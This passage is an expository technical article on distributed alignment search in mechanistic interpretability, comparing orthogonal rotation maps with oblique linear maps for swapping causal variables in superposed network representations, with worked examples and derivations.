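# Orthogonal and oblique linear maps for finding causal variables in superposed representations

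## Swapping a variable inside a neural network

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for testing whether a neural network solves a task the way a simple algorithm would. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies which computations trained networks perform. A researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate steps, then uses DAS to search the network for something that corresponds to one of them. The usual form of DAS can only rotate the network's internal coordinate system, which keeps all the axes at right angles to each other. Separate research on how networks store information predicts that the variables worth finding lie along overlapping directions that are not at right angles. Some researchers have therefore dropped the right-angle constraint, though the extra freedom creates new problems.

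The theory behind DAS is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, start from the fact that anyone with a neural network's weights can write down every number involved in an answer and still not know why the network gave it. They compare this to the weather or an economy, where people deal with many small interacting quantities by grouping them into a few large ones. An algorithm such as "add the ones, then add the tens" describes a network at that coarser level.

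Many algorithms, including a large enough lookup table, give the right answer to every sum, so a network's correct answers are weak evidence that it uses any particular one. Under causal abstraction, the network and the algorithm should also respond in the same way when someone changes an intermediate variable of the algorithm partway through and makes the corresponding change inside the network.

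### The carry example

For example, the addition algorithm taught in school adds the ones digits, sets a variable called "carry" to 1 if the result exceeds 9 and to 0 otherwise, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes this algorithm. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the following pair of sums.

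The *base*, the input whose computation the experimenter will alter, is 27 + 64. Its ones digits give 7 + 4 = 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. The *source*, the input that supplies the new value, is 18 + 11. Its ones digits give 8 + 1 = 9, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 29. If we run the algorithm on the base again but overwrite its carry with the source's 0, the ones digit is still 1, the tens digits give 2 + 6 = 8 with no carry to add, and the output is 81.

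The answer 81 is useful because it is wrong for both sums. When an experimenter makes the matching change inside a language model, the model still gives 91 if the change does nothing, and gives 29 if the change copies everything from the source. Only a change that moves the carry and leaves the digits alone should give 81. The same pair also works in reverse. With 18 + 11 as the base and the carry from 27 + 64, the algorithm gives 39.

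This operation is called a *swap*, or an interchange intervention in the literature. It is trivial in the algorithm, where the carry is a named variable, but a network has no variable with that label. Instead it has an *activation*, written h, which is the vector of d numbers that the network holds at one layer and one position in the text. Each number is the value of one neuron. In BERT-base, an older language model used in the original DAS experiments, d is 768.

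The crudest way to swap is to pick a few neurons, copy their values from the source run into the base run, and let the rest of the network carry on. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, object that there are far too many groups of neurons to try, and that a variable need not have neurons of its own anyway. They show the second problem with a network of two neurons. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true and 0 for false, and has to report whether both are true. Its neurons hold

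h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

where the constants are the cosine and sine of 20°. The network reports "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, and it gets all four cases right.

With "false, true" as the base and "true, true" as the source, swapping the variable for the first input gives the algorithm two trues, so it outputs "true". In the network, the base activation is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source's value for the first neuron is 0.60, so the swap produces (0.60, 0.94). These values sum to 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The test therefore wrongly implies that the network has no variable for its first input.

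The error comes from the choice of coordinates. Rotating the activation by −20° gives two new coordinates that are exactly x₁ and x₂. If we swap the first coordinate and rotate back, the activation becomes (0.60, 1.28). Its entries sum to 1.88, and the network correctly outputs "true".

### How DAS finds the rotation

In a network with hundreds of neurons nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. An *alignment map*, written Φ, is an invertible function that turns an activation into new coordinates. Classical DAS uses a *rotation map*, which is an orthogonal matrix: its inverse is its transpose Φᵀ, and it preserves all lengths and angles. (Reflections count as well, despite the name.) One round of training goes like this:

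1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and record the activations h_b and h_s at the chosen layer and position.
2. Rotate both, which gives Φh_b and Φh_s.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of Φh_b by the first k coordinates of Φh_s, and leave the other d − k alone.
4. Rotate the result back with Φᵀ.
5. Put this new activation where h_b was and let the network finish its run.
6. Compare the output with the one the algorithm gives under the same swap. For the pair above, the target is 81.
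7. Adjust Φ by gradient descent so that the network gives the target a higher probability next time, and move on to another pair.

Training changes only Φ, and the network's weights stay frozen. The researcher chooses the layer, the position and the number k by hand, usually by trying several options.

The score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

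IIA = (swaps where network and algorithm agree) / (swaps tried).

An exact abstraction needs 100%. Anything lower counts as a partial match, and researchers mostly use it to rank one hypothesised algorithm against another.

An IIA score means little unless the reader knows which input pairs it was measured on. When the base and source have the same carry, the algorithm predicts no change, so a swap that does nothing counts as a success. Mueller and colleagues therefore choose source inputs for which swapping different variables should produce different outputs, and they discard inputs the model gets wrong even without a swap. On the carry, DAS reached 65% at its best layer in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B, so it is very uncertain whether these models compute a carry at all.

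Elsewhere the method did much better than swapping neurons. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects match in kind, meaning that both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The natural algorithm computes one equality for each pair and then compares the two results. DAS found these two intermediate variables with an IIA of 100%, while a search over groups of neurons got no further than 60%. (These are the best of three runs, scored on the training pairs, but the gap is large.)

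In their other experiment, on a BERT model, DAS found a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", with 100% IIA. A further rotation then split the same coordinates almost perfectly into two parts, each holding the identity of one of the words, so the swap had moved both identities together. The perfect score showed that these coordinates were enough to control the output in the predicted way, but not that the network had already computed the entailment at that point.

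### Features as directions, and superposition

Whether a rotation is the right kind of map depends on how activations store information. The usual working assumption is that each *feature*, some property of the input such as "is written in French", has its own direction in activation space. When feature i has the value z_i, the network adds the vector a_i, scaled by z_i, to the activation. With all the directions as columns of a matrix A, and all the values in a vector z, this is

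h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … = Az.

The two-neuron network above fits this form exactly, with feature directions a₁ = (0.94, 0.34) and a₂ = (−0.34, 0.94). A rotation could separate these directions because they are at right angles (a₁·a₂ = 0).

A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model plausibly represents many more properties than it has neurons in a layer. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks get around this limit through *superposition*, which means storing features along directions that are not mutually orthogonal. This overlap causes *interference*, where measuring one feature along its direction also picks up a bit of every active feature that overlaps with it.

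The evidence came from very small networks. The lecture notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) describe experiments in which networks were trained to reconstruct invented features after passing them through a layer with fewer neurons than features. A purely linear network kept the most important features at right angles and discarded the rest. So did a nonlinear network whose features were active most of the time. But when the features were usually zero and the output passed through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, the network kept more features than the layer had dimensions, and they were no longer all at right angles.

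The trade makes sense because rare features are seldom active together and the ReLU can remove small errors. How far it applies to large models is less clear. The experimenter knows a toy network's features and can read their directions off the weights, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the features of a trained language model are usually unknown and have to be estimated.

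### A rotated code is not a superposed one

Shi and colleagues explain that a neuron can respond to several unrelated features without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating the whole arrangement by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features. The feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating back by 45° fully recovers the original features.

The table sets that case beside one with real overlap, where the two directions are 60° apart.

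| Code | a₁ | a₂ | Neuron 1 holds | Neuron 2 holds | a₁·a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | z₁ | z₂ | 0 |
| Rotated by 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.71z₁ − 0.71z₂ | 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂ | 0 |
| Overlapping at 60° | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | z₁ + 0.5z₂ | 0.87z₂ | 0.5 |

Neurons can mislead in the other direction as well. In the last row the second neuron responds to a single feature and looks perfectly clean, although the two directions overlap. For this reason Shi and colleagues define superposition by the angles between feature directions and leave the neurons out of it. (They also require that some decoder can recover the feature values, since a jumble that nobody can read back is no use as storage.)

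No rotation can repair the last row. Apply any orthogonal Φ to both directions and take the inner product again:

(Φa₁)·(Φa₂) = a₁ᵀΦᵀΦa₂ = a₁·a₂,

because ΦᵀΦ is the identity matrix. If some rotation gave each feature a coordinate of its own, the rotated directions would lie along different axes and their inner product would be zero. Here it is 0.5 before the rotation and 0.5 after it. A rotation can undo the mixing of features across neurons, but the overlap between the features themselves comes through untouched.

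### Right angles against overlap

Classical DAS looks for variables along axes at right angles, but according to the leading account of how networks store features, many features are not at right angles to each other. If that account is correct, swapping one variable may disturb others. A low IIA could then mean either that the network lacks the variable or only that no rotation isolates it.

The obvious response is to let Φ be an *oblique map*, an invertible matrix that is not orthogonal. The swap only requires Φ to be invertible. Geiger and colleagues say that Φ need not in principle be orthogonal, and that they keep it orthogonal to rotate the activation without rescaling it.

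A map with enough freedom can succeed on any network, which is a reason to limit that freedom. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can perfectly align any network with any algorithm. The paper also reports 100% IIA on untrained language models with random weights, in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

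Rotations are much less prone to this problem, but they don't avoid it entirely. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that did no better than chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but the IIA began to climb once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They conclude that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. That is a reasonable conclusion from the small networks, but the rising IIA in the wide ones makes it less convincing.

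Oblique maps are more flexible than rotations because they can measure a variable along one direction and change the activation along another. They are still linear, so they are less flexible than unrestricted nonlinear maps. Using separate directions might let a swap work despite the overlap between features, or it might let the swap connect two directions that are unrelated in the network's own computation.

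## What a rotation and an oblique map each do in a swap

An alignment map for BERT-base is a 768 × 768 matrix, but a swap of one coordinate depends on only two vectors. The *read direction* r measures the variable in an activation, and the swap changes the activation along the *write direction* w.

### The formula for a swap

Sutter and colleagues derive the formula in *Parasite Features*, and it takes only a few lines. Take any invertible matrix Φ. Let r be its first row and w the first column of its inverse. The first coordinate of Φh is then r·h, so swapping that coordinate changes the base's coordinates in one place, by the amount r·(h_s − h_b). Writing e₁ for the vector (1, 0, …, 0), the new coordinates are

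Φh_b + [r·(h_s − h_b)] e₁.

Multiplying by Φ⁻¹ takes us back to activation space. It turns Φh_b into h_b, and it turns e₁ into the first column of Φ⁻¹, which is w. So

h_new = h_b + [r·(h_s − h_b)] w.

In words, the swap measures how far the source and the base differ along r, and adds that much of w to the base.

The vectors r and w can't be chosen entirely freely, because ΦΦ⁻¹ is the identity matrix and so r·w = 1. The new activation's dot product with r is therefore r·h_b + r·(h_s − h_b) = r·h_s, the source's value. Because ΦΦ⁻¹ is the identity, every other row of Φ is also orthogonal to w, so the other d − 1 coordinates keep their base values.

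The swap doesn't use those other rows directly, but together with r they determine w. Sutter and colleagues also show the converse, that any r and w with r·w = 1 belong to some invertible matrix. One such matrix has r as its first row and d − 1 independent vectors orthogonal to w as its remaining rows. No combination of those vectors equals r, because every combination has inner product 0 with w, while r has inner product 1. The rows are therefore independent, so the matrix is invertible.

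For a rotation, Φ⁻¹ = Φᵀ, and the first column of the inverse is simply the first row. Read and write directions coincide in a single vector v, whose length is 1 because v·v = 1:

h_new = h_b + [v·(h_s − h_b)] v.

We can check this on the two-neuron network that computes whether both inputs are true. Its v is (0.94, 0.34), the base is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source is (0.60, 1.28). The source minus the base is (0.94, 0.34), which has inner product 1 with v, so the swap adds v once to the base and gives (0.60, 1.28), as before.

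A swap differs from one made with a rotation when r and w point in different directions. Rescaling the rotated axes or shifting the activations doesn't change it. If Φ only stretches or shrinks those axes, r might double in length while w halves, and the two changes cancel. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) uses a map that shifts each activation by a learned vector b before multiplying. Both h_b and h_s get the same b, so it cancels in the difference.

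### Two overlapping features

Suppose a network with two neurons stores two features along a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). These are unit vectors with inner product 0.6, so the angle θ between them is about 53°.

In the base, only feature 2 is present, so z = (0, 1) and the activation is h_b = (0.6, 0.8). In the source, only feature 1 is present, so z = (1, 0) and h_s = (1, 0). We want to copy feature 1 from the source and leave feature 2 alone, so the result should be z = (1, 1), which has the activation (1.6, 0.8).

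Only a₂ has a nonzero component on the second neuron, so we can recover the feature values from an activation with z₂ = h₂/0.8 and z₁ = h₁ − 0.6z₂. The table uses the formula with h_s − h_b = (0.4, −0.8).

| Swap of feature 1 | r | w | r·(h_s − h_b) | New activation | New z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, along a₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.4 | (1, 0.8) | (0.4, 1) |
| Rotation, at right angles to a₂ | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | (1.24, 0.32) | (1, 0.4) |
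| Oblique | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) |

The swap along a₁ changes the representation in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Feature 1 is absent from the base, but the base still measures 0.6 along a₁ because feature 2 contributes to the measurement. The source measures 1, so the swap adds 0.4 of a₁ when it should add 1, and feature 1 ends up at 0.4.

The vector (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to a₂, so feature 2 can't affect the measurement. But the swap also has to write along this vector, which lowers the second neuron from 0.8 to 0.32. Feature 1 gets the correct value, but feature 2 drops from 1 to 0.4.

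An oblique map can read at right angles to a₂ and write along a₁. Its read direction r = (1, −0.75) has inner product 1 with a₁ and 0 with a₂, so it measures feature 1 and nothing else, and the result is exact. This r is the first row of A⁻¹, the inverse of the matrix of feature directions. With Φ = A⁻¹ the new coordinates are the feature values themselves, since A⁻¹h = A⁻¹Az = z. (With more features than dimensions, A has no inverse, and this solution isn't available.)

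Grant and colleagues explain the advantage of oblique maps in a similar way. They write the activation as a sum of contributions from each variable and solve for one of them. If the directions are at right angles, taking the dot product of the activation with one direction removes all the other contributions. Otherwise those contributions remain, and the equation here is z₁ = a₁·h − 0.6z₂. They describe this as defining each variable in linear terms of the others. That wording could mislead, because feature 1 doesn't depend on feature 2. The −0.6z₂ term only subtracts what feature 2 added to the measurement a₁·h.

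The errors have a simple general form. Write Δz₁ and Δz₂ for the source value minus the base value of each feature, and let both directions have length 1. Measured along a₁, the activations differ by

a₁·(h_s − h_b) = Δz₁ + cos θ · Δz₂.

The swap adds Δz₁ + cos θ · Δz₂ to feature 1, which should have changed by Δz₁, so feature 1 is off by cos θ · Δz₂. Feature 2 does not change.

For the other rotation, let u be the unit vector at right angles to a₂, so u = (a₁ − cos θ · a₂)/sin θ. Its inner product with a₁ is sin θ. The swap measures sin θ · Δz₁, and adds

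sin θ · Δz₁ · u = Δz₁ (a₁ − cos θ · a₂).

Feature 1 changes by exactly Δz₁, but feature 2, which should stay the same, changes by −cos θ · Δz₁. In the example, the two errors are 0.6 × (−1) and −0.6 × 1, which accounts for both values of 0.4 in the table.

The input pairs determine how visible these errors are. If the base and the source differ only in feature 1, then Δz₂ = 0, and the swap along a₁ is exact however much the features overlap. A test that used only such pairs would not detect the errors.

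IIA scores only the final output, so it can miss this too. Suppose the rest of the network outputs whether each feature's value is above 0.5. If both features take only the values 0 and 1, there are 16 combinations of base and source. Swapping along a₁ and swapping along (0.8, −0.6) each give the predicted output in 12 of them. Swapping along the unit vector halfway between the two, roughly (0.95, −0.32), gives it in all 16. On the pair in the table, this swap leaves both features at 0.75, which is wrong for both but still above the threshold.

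So a rotation can reach an IIA of 100% on features that overlap at 53°. Because DAS trains on outputs, it can converge to this compromise. A perfect score under a rotation is therefore weak evidence that the variables are at right angles, and the errors would still affect a network that used the exact feature values.

### Swapping several coordinates

Researchers often give a variable more than one coordinate. Let R be the matrix of the first k rows of Φ, and W the matrix of the first k columns of Φ⁻¹. The same steps as before give

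h_new = h_b + WR(h_s − h_b), with RW = I.

For k = 1 this is the earlier formula. Grant and colleagues write the swap with a *mask* D, a diagonal matrix with ones in the k swapped positions and zeros elsewhere. Rearranging their expression gives the same result, because Φ⁻¹DΦ = WR.

The matrix WR is a *projection*, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once: (WR)(WR) = W(RW)R = WR. It splits every activation h into a part WRh, which the swap copies from the source, and a part h − WRh, which it keeps from the base. For a rotation, W = Rᵀ, so the projection is RᵀR, which is symmetric. It projects the activation perpendicularly onto the chosen subspace, so the copied part is at right angles to the kept part. With an oblique projection, the two parts are generally not at right angles.

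A natural response to a low IIA is to raise k, but this doesn't solve the overlap. Let P be the projection that a rotation swap applies, for any k. To copy feature 1 exactly it needs Pa₁ = a₁, and to leave feature 2 alone it needs Pa₂ = 0. Because P is symmetric,

a₁·a₂ = (Pa₁)·a₂ = a₁·(Pa₂) = 0.

A rotation can make an exact swap only if the two features are at right angles. With a larger k, the rotation may give a better compromise, or it may copy both features together. In the two-neuron example, a rotation with k = 2 can only copy both.

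### How much freedom each map has

Φ has far more entries than are needed to specify the swap it performs. The swap depends only on the projection WR, and WR depends only on two subspaces, the one it writes into and the one it ignores.

A k-dimensional subspace takes k(d − k) numbers to specify. Listing k vectors that span it takes kd numbers, but k² of those only determine which spanning set is used. In a rotation swap, the ignored subspace must be the orthogonal complement of the written one, so the swap has only k(d − k) free parameters. In an oblique swap, the ignored subspace can be specified separately, which takes another k(d − k) numbers and brings the total to 2k(d − k). For one coordinate in BERT-base, where d = 768, a rotation swap has 767 free parameters and an oblique swap has 1,534.

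In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran a version of DAS on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096-dimensional activations. Their rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries, but the right-angle constraint leaves only about 8.4 million free. Their method also learned k during training, and in the successful runs each variable took up 5–10% of the dimensions. So k was roughly 205 to 410, and between 0.8 and 1.5 million parameters affected the swap of one variable. An oblique map would have twice as many parameters affecting the swap.

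The number of parameters is largest at k = d/2 and falls to zero at k = d, because the swap then copies the whole activation. Grant and colleagues mostly tried k = 16 and k = d/2 and kept whichever worked better. For their networks with 128-dimensional activations, k = 64 gives 4,096 parameters for a rotation and 8,192 for an oblique map.

Doubling the parameters lets the direction we read from, r, differ from the direction we write to, w. Any two directions that aren't exactly at right angles can serve as r and w, because we can rescale them until r·w = 1. Sutter and colleagues' theorem on spurious variables under invertible linear maps depends on this.

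### Why a small addition to a rotation is enough

For one coordinate, a rotation needs very little help to perform every oblique swap. The vectors r and w span at most a plane, however large d is. Choose a rotation whose first axis points along r and whose second axis lies in the same plane, and rescale so that r has length 1. In these axes r = (1, 0) and w = (1, t), where t is the tangent of the angle between them, with a sign that depends on which way the second axis points. All the other coordinates of both vectors are zero. Now apply the matrix

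L = [1, 0; −t, 1], whose inverse is L⁻¹ = [1, 0; t, 1],

to the first two coordinates (the semicolon separates the rows). The first row of L is r and the first column of its inverse is w, as required. So a rotation followed by a free 2×2 matrix yields every oblique swap of one coordinate, and a single extra number t is already enough.

In the two-feature example, the rescaled read direction is (0.8, −0.6), the second axis is a₂, and t = 0.75. With a pure rotation, the swap adds 0.8 times the read direction, which lowers feature 2 by 0.6. With the matrix L, the swap also adds 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 times a₂, which exactly cancels that decrease.

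Sutter and colleagues use maps of this kind in their experiments. They rotate the full activation, apply an invertible 2×2 matrix to the first two coordinates, and swap the first coordinate. By the plane argument, these maps can perform every one-coordinate swap that the full class of invertible matrices can, so the results bear on oblique maps in general. This holds even though Sutter and colleagues fairly describe the family as only marginally more expressive than rotations.

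Such a small addition has this effect because it makes the second row of the rotation matter. That row makes no difference in a pure rotation swap of one coordinate, but it helps set the write direction once the 2×2 matrix mixes the first two coordinates. The parameter count agrees, with d − 1 for the direction of r, d − 2 for the second axis, and 1 for t, giving 2(d − 1) in total.

In training, Sutter and colleagues restricted the 2×2 matrix further, to symmetric matrices with positive eigenvalues. This doesn't limit which one-coordinate swaps the map can perform. The rotation can already place the plane anywhere and turn it freely, so the matrix only has to set the angle between r and w. Matrices of this type can produce any angle below 90°.

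A similar restriction matters more in Grant and colleagues' construction, which multiplies a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues by a diagonal matrix and has no free rotation. For a swap of the first coordinate, this forces r₁w₁ ≥ 1, where r₁ and w₁ are the first entries of r and w. A rotation swap along v has r₁w₁ = v₁², which is less than 1 unless v is the first neuron's axis. Their family of "linear" maps therefore leaves out nearly all rotation swaps, and the same happens for larger k. When such a map scores higher than a rotation, the reason can't simply be that the search covered a larger set containing all the rotations.

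### Amplification

An oblique swap can change an activation by more than the distance between the base and source activations. The change has length |r·(h_s − h_b)| |w|, which is at most |r||w| times the length of h_s − h_b. Since r·w = 1, the factor |r||w| equals 1 divided by the cosine of the angle between r and w. It is 1 for a rotation and greater than 1 when r and w point in different directions. For the oblique swap in the example, |r| = 1.25 and |w| = 1, so the factor is 1.25.

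The swap in this example has to amplify the difference between the base and source activations, because they are only 0.89 apart and the correct change, a₁, has length 1. A rotation can't lengthen the difference, as Sutter and colleagues point out, so no rotation swap could have produced the right answer on this pair, whatever its direction or k.

For an exact swap between two features separated by an angle θ, the largest possible amplification is 1/sin θ, which is 1.15 at 60°, 2 at 30°, and 5.8 at 10°. The swap amplifies whatever lies along r, including noise and features the researcher hasn't thought of. At 10°, an unrelated difference of 0.1 along r would change feature 1 by about 0.58. An oblique map that is exact in theory may therefore be unreliable in practice when the features nearly coincide.

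### Right angles between different variables

In this literature, "orthogonal" refers to two constraints that are easy to confuse. The first, r = w, caused the errors above and applies within a single swap, even when the researcher is looking for only one variable. The second requires different variables to occupy subspaces at right angles to each other, and it applies only when several variables share one rotation.

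Wu and colleagues told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay between two given prices. One of their hypothesised algorithms has two true-or-false variables, one for whether the amount is above the lower price and one for whether it is below the upper price. A single rotation gives each variable its own block of coordinates. Each column of Φ⁻¹ is the direction in activation space for one coordinate. For a rotation, these columns are all at right angles to each other, so the two blocks are too. Grant and colleagues make the same argument and note that it fails for a general invertible matrix.

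Geiger and colleagues' original definition of a distributed swap is looser than this. It only requires the blocks to be at right angles in the new coordinates, which separate blocks of coordinates always are. This requirement constrains the angles between the original directions only if the map is a rotation.

Either constraint, r = w or right angles between variables, can hold without the other. If a researcher trains a separate rotation for each feature in the example, the two learned directions might be a₁ and a₂. Each swap then has r = w, but the two variables are 53° apart. In three dimensions, an oblique map can have write directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). The first two are at right angles, but the read direction for the first is (1, 0, −0.75) because it must also be orthogonal to the third write direction, so r and w differ.

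Training a separate rotation for each variable therefore doesn't remove the errors caused by overlap, because they arise within one swap and each rotation still has r = w. In the two-feature example, separate rotations also don't allow a better compromise than one shared rotation. The halfway direction that passed all 16 tests for feature 1 has a mirror image that does the same for feature 2, and those two directions happen to be at right angles, so one shared rotation can supply both.

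Separate rotations also make it harder to swap two variables together. Under a shared map, whether a rotation or oblique, the two swaps change different coordinates, so their order doesn't matter. With separate rotations along a₁ and a₂, the result depends on which swap comes first. For example, copying both features from a source with z = (1, 1) into an input with z = (0, 0) should give (1, 1), but it gives (1.6, 0.64) if feature 1 is swapped first and (0.64, 1.6) if feature 2 is swapped first.

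There is little direct evidence on how much requiring variables to be at right angles lowers IIA in trained networks. On Alpaca, which answered 85% of the questions correctly, the best IIA was 0.90 for an algorithm with only the lower-price variable and 0.86 for one with both price variables. Wu and colleagues conclude that aligning several variables at once is harder. The right-angle requirement could be part of the reason, but the two-variable algorithm also makes more predictions for the network to match, and the gap is small.

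Grant and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat a count and found that IIA under a rotation tended to rise with network width. They speculate that any two variables are more likely to be at right angles in wider networks. This is plausible given the error formulas, because the typical cosine between two random directions is about 1/√d, or 0.22 in 20 dimensions and 0.09 in 128. But they didn't test the explanation, and a wider network also gives the rotation more free parameters, since k(d − k) grows with d.

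## Whether right angles in activation space are meaningful

Classical DAS reads and writes a variable along the same vector, but Geiger and colleagues don't claim that networks work this way. In their appendix, they explain that the map need not be orthogonal and discuss using a curved map for variables that lie on a curved surface in activation space. They expect curved maps to be hard to compute, and think the linear connections inside networks make them unlikely to be necessary. They don't consider oblique maps there, and neither objection applies to these because they are linear and easy to compute.

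Their stated aim of rotating the activation without rescaling it doesn't explain the constraint either, because rescaling the rotated axes leaves a swap unchanged. Any invertible matrix is a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then a second rotation, so the constraint in effect rules out only rotating again after the stretch.

### The practical reasons

A rotation is convenient mainly because it never magnifies rounding errors. A general matrix can drift during training towards one that has no inverse, and then undoing the map makes tiny errors large. Because a rotation's inverse is its transpose, the swap also needs no matrix inversion, but this saves little time, since a GPU inverts a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in a fraction of a second.

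Rotations also limit how far a swap can push an activation. The part copied from the source is at right angles to the part kept from the base, so the squares of their lengths add, and

|h_new|² ≤ |h_b|² + |h_s|².

If the base and the source have the same length, the result of an orthogonal swap is at most 1.41 times as long. An oblique swap has no limit of this kind, and a network may behave strangely on activations much larger than any that occurred in training. Limiting amplification is therefore an advantage of rotations, but it also prevents them from making an exact swap when features overlap.

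Geiger and colleagues report that the starting matrix affects which solution training reaches, so they ran several random seeds and kept the best. They don't claim that rotations train stably.

These are all reasons to keep Φ well behaved, but requiring right angles is only one way to do that. Another would be to allow oblique maps but cap |r||w|, the factor by which a swap can amplify a difference. A cap of 2 would still permit an exact swap between two features 30° apart.

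### Random directions and learned ones

A different defence of rotations is that overlap hardly matters in a large network, because the typical cosine between random directions is only about 1/√d. (If one of the two unit vectors is the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the other. The squares of that vector's d entries sum to 1, so each averages 1/d.) With d = 4,096, as in Alpaca, that is 1/64. A swap along one feature's own direction would then pick up about 1.6% of the change in another feature. (With many features active together, the errors would add up to more.)

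But the feature directions in a trained network aren't random. In the toy networks that Bau describes, they settle into regular arrangements, such as the corners of regular polytopes. Sometimes two features share a single dimension, each taking half of it. If the features have equal length, they then lie on the same line, which is as far from a right angle as possible.

Hierarchies also produce overlapping directions, even in a theory built on right angles. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a second vector at right angles to it. If those two parts are equally long, the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" are only 45° apart. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds this kind of hierarchical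 structure in the output word vectors of Gemma 2B, and argues that it can arise just from which words tend to appear together. Related words would then have related directions for statistical reasons, whatever the network does with them.

Opposites should overlap as well, since one would expect a word for joy to score negatively on a direction for sadness.

The variables in a DAS experiment are usually related in this way. The carry in an addition depends on the two ones digits, and Alpaca's two price variables both depend on the same amount. Swapping the carry must leave the ones digits unchanged, but the typical angle between random directions gives little reason to expect these particular features to be nearly orthogonal.

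### The same function with different angles

The main argument against relying on angles is that they depend on how we write the network down. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix B. For any invertible matrix M, we can record the activation as Mh and replace the weights with BM⁻¹. The next layer still computes BM⁻¹Mh = Bh, so every output stays the same. But the feature directions change from aᵢ to Maᵢ, and their inner products change from aᵢ·aⱼ to aᵢᵀMᵀMaⱼ.

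Some of these changes give networks that training could just as well have produced. For example, suppose two ReLU neurons store features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. If we double the weights going into the first neuron and halve the weights coming out of it, the network computes exactly the same function, because ReLU(2x) = 2ReLU(x). But the features now lie along (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the angle between them is about 53° (cosine 3/5).

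The type of swap changes along with the angles. A rotation swap along v in the new description reads v·M(h_s − h_b). Multiplying by M⁻¹ to get back to the old description gives

h_new = h_b + [(Mᵀv)·(h_s − h_b)] M⁻¹v.

This is a swap with r = Mᵀv and w = M⁻¹v. These vectors still satisfy r·w = 1 but generally point in different directions, so a rotation swap in one description becomes an oblique swap in the other. The same happens in the other direction. For the two ReLU neurons, a rotation swap along (0.71, 0.71) in the original network becomes, after the doubling, a swap that reads along (0.35, 0.71) and writes along (1.41, 0.71).

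An oblique map is therefore a rotation under a different inner product. For any invertible Φ, define the inner product of x and y as (Φx)·(Φy) instead of x·y. The columns of Φ⁻¹ are then at right angles and have length 1, because Φ turns them into the coordinate axes. When we let training choose any invertible Φ, we are letting it choose an inner product too. (This has its limits, since no inner product can put more than d directions at right angles to each other.)

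In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish write directions from read directions by how they change when h becomes Mh. A write direction w becomes Mw because it is a difference between activations. A read direction r becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀr so that it gives the same measurement as before. They prove that no rule for turning read directions into write directions works for every M, except the one that sends everything to zero, so converting between them requires choosing an inner product first. A rotation swap uses the same list of numbers to read and to write, so it uses the ordinary inner product even if the researcher did not mean to choose one.

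How much this matters depends on the part of the network. Attention compares a query vector with a key vector by their inner product, so we can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix M and all keys by (M⁻¹)ᵀ without changing the output, even though this can change the angles between keys. Rotary position encodings, which many models use, restrict the choice of M, but some allowed choices still change angles. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarities. It could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function.

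This change doesn't affect the *residual stream*, the running activation that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Researchers often apply DAS there.

One could also reply that a researcher studies one trained network, and that its angles are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, and ask only that researchers show the geometry is stable across training runs before they attribute it to anything more general than the one run they studied.

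### What normalisation layers add

Transformers do restrict M on the residual stream. Before a block of the network reads the stream, a normalisation layer rescales it. Root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm) divides the activation by its length, up to a constant. A rotation Q doesn't change lengths, so

RMSNorm(Qh) = Qh/|Qh| = Q RMSNorm(h).

In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) use this to prove that a whole transformer can run in rotated coordinates. If we rotate the word embeddings and the output of every block, and undo the rotation in the weights that read the residual stream, the predictions stay exactly the same. They call this computational invariance and use it to compress models by rotating each block's activations onto their principal components and deleting the components with the least variance. LLaMA-2 70B kept 99% of its zero-shot performance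 after losing up to 25% of its parameters.

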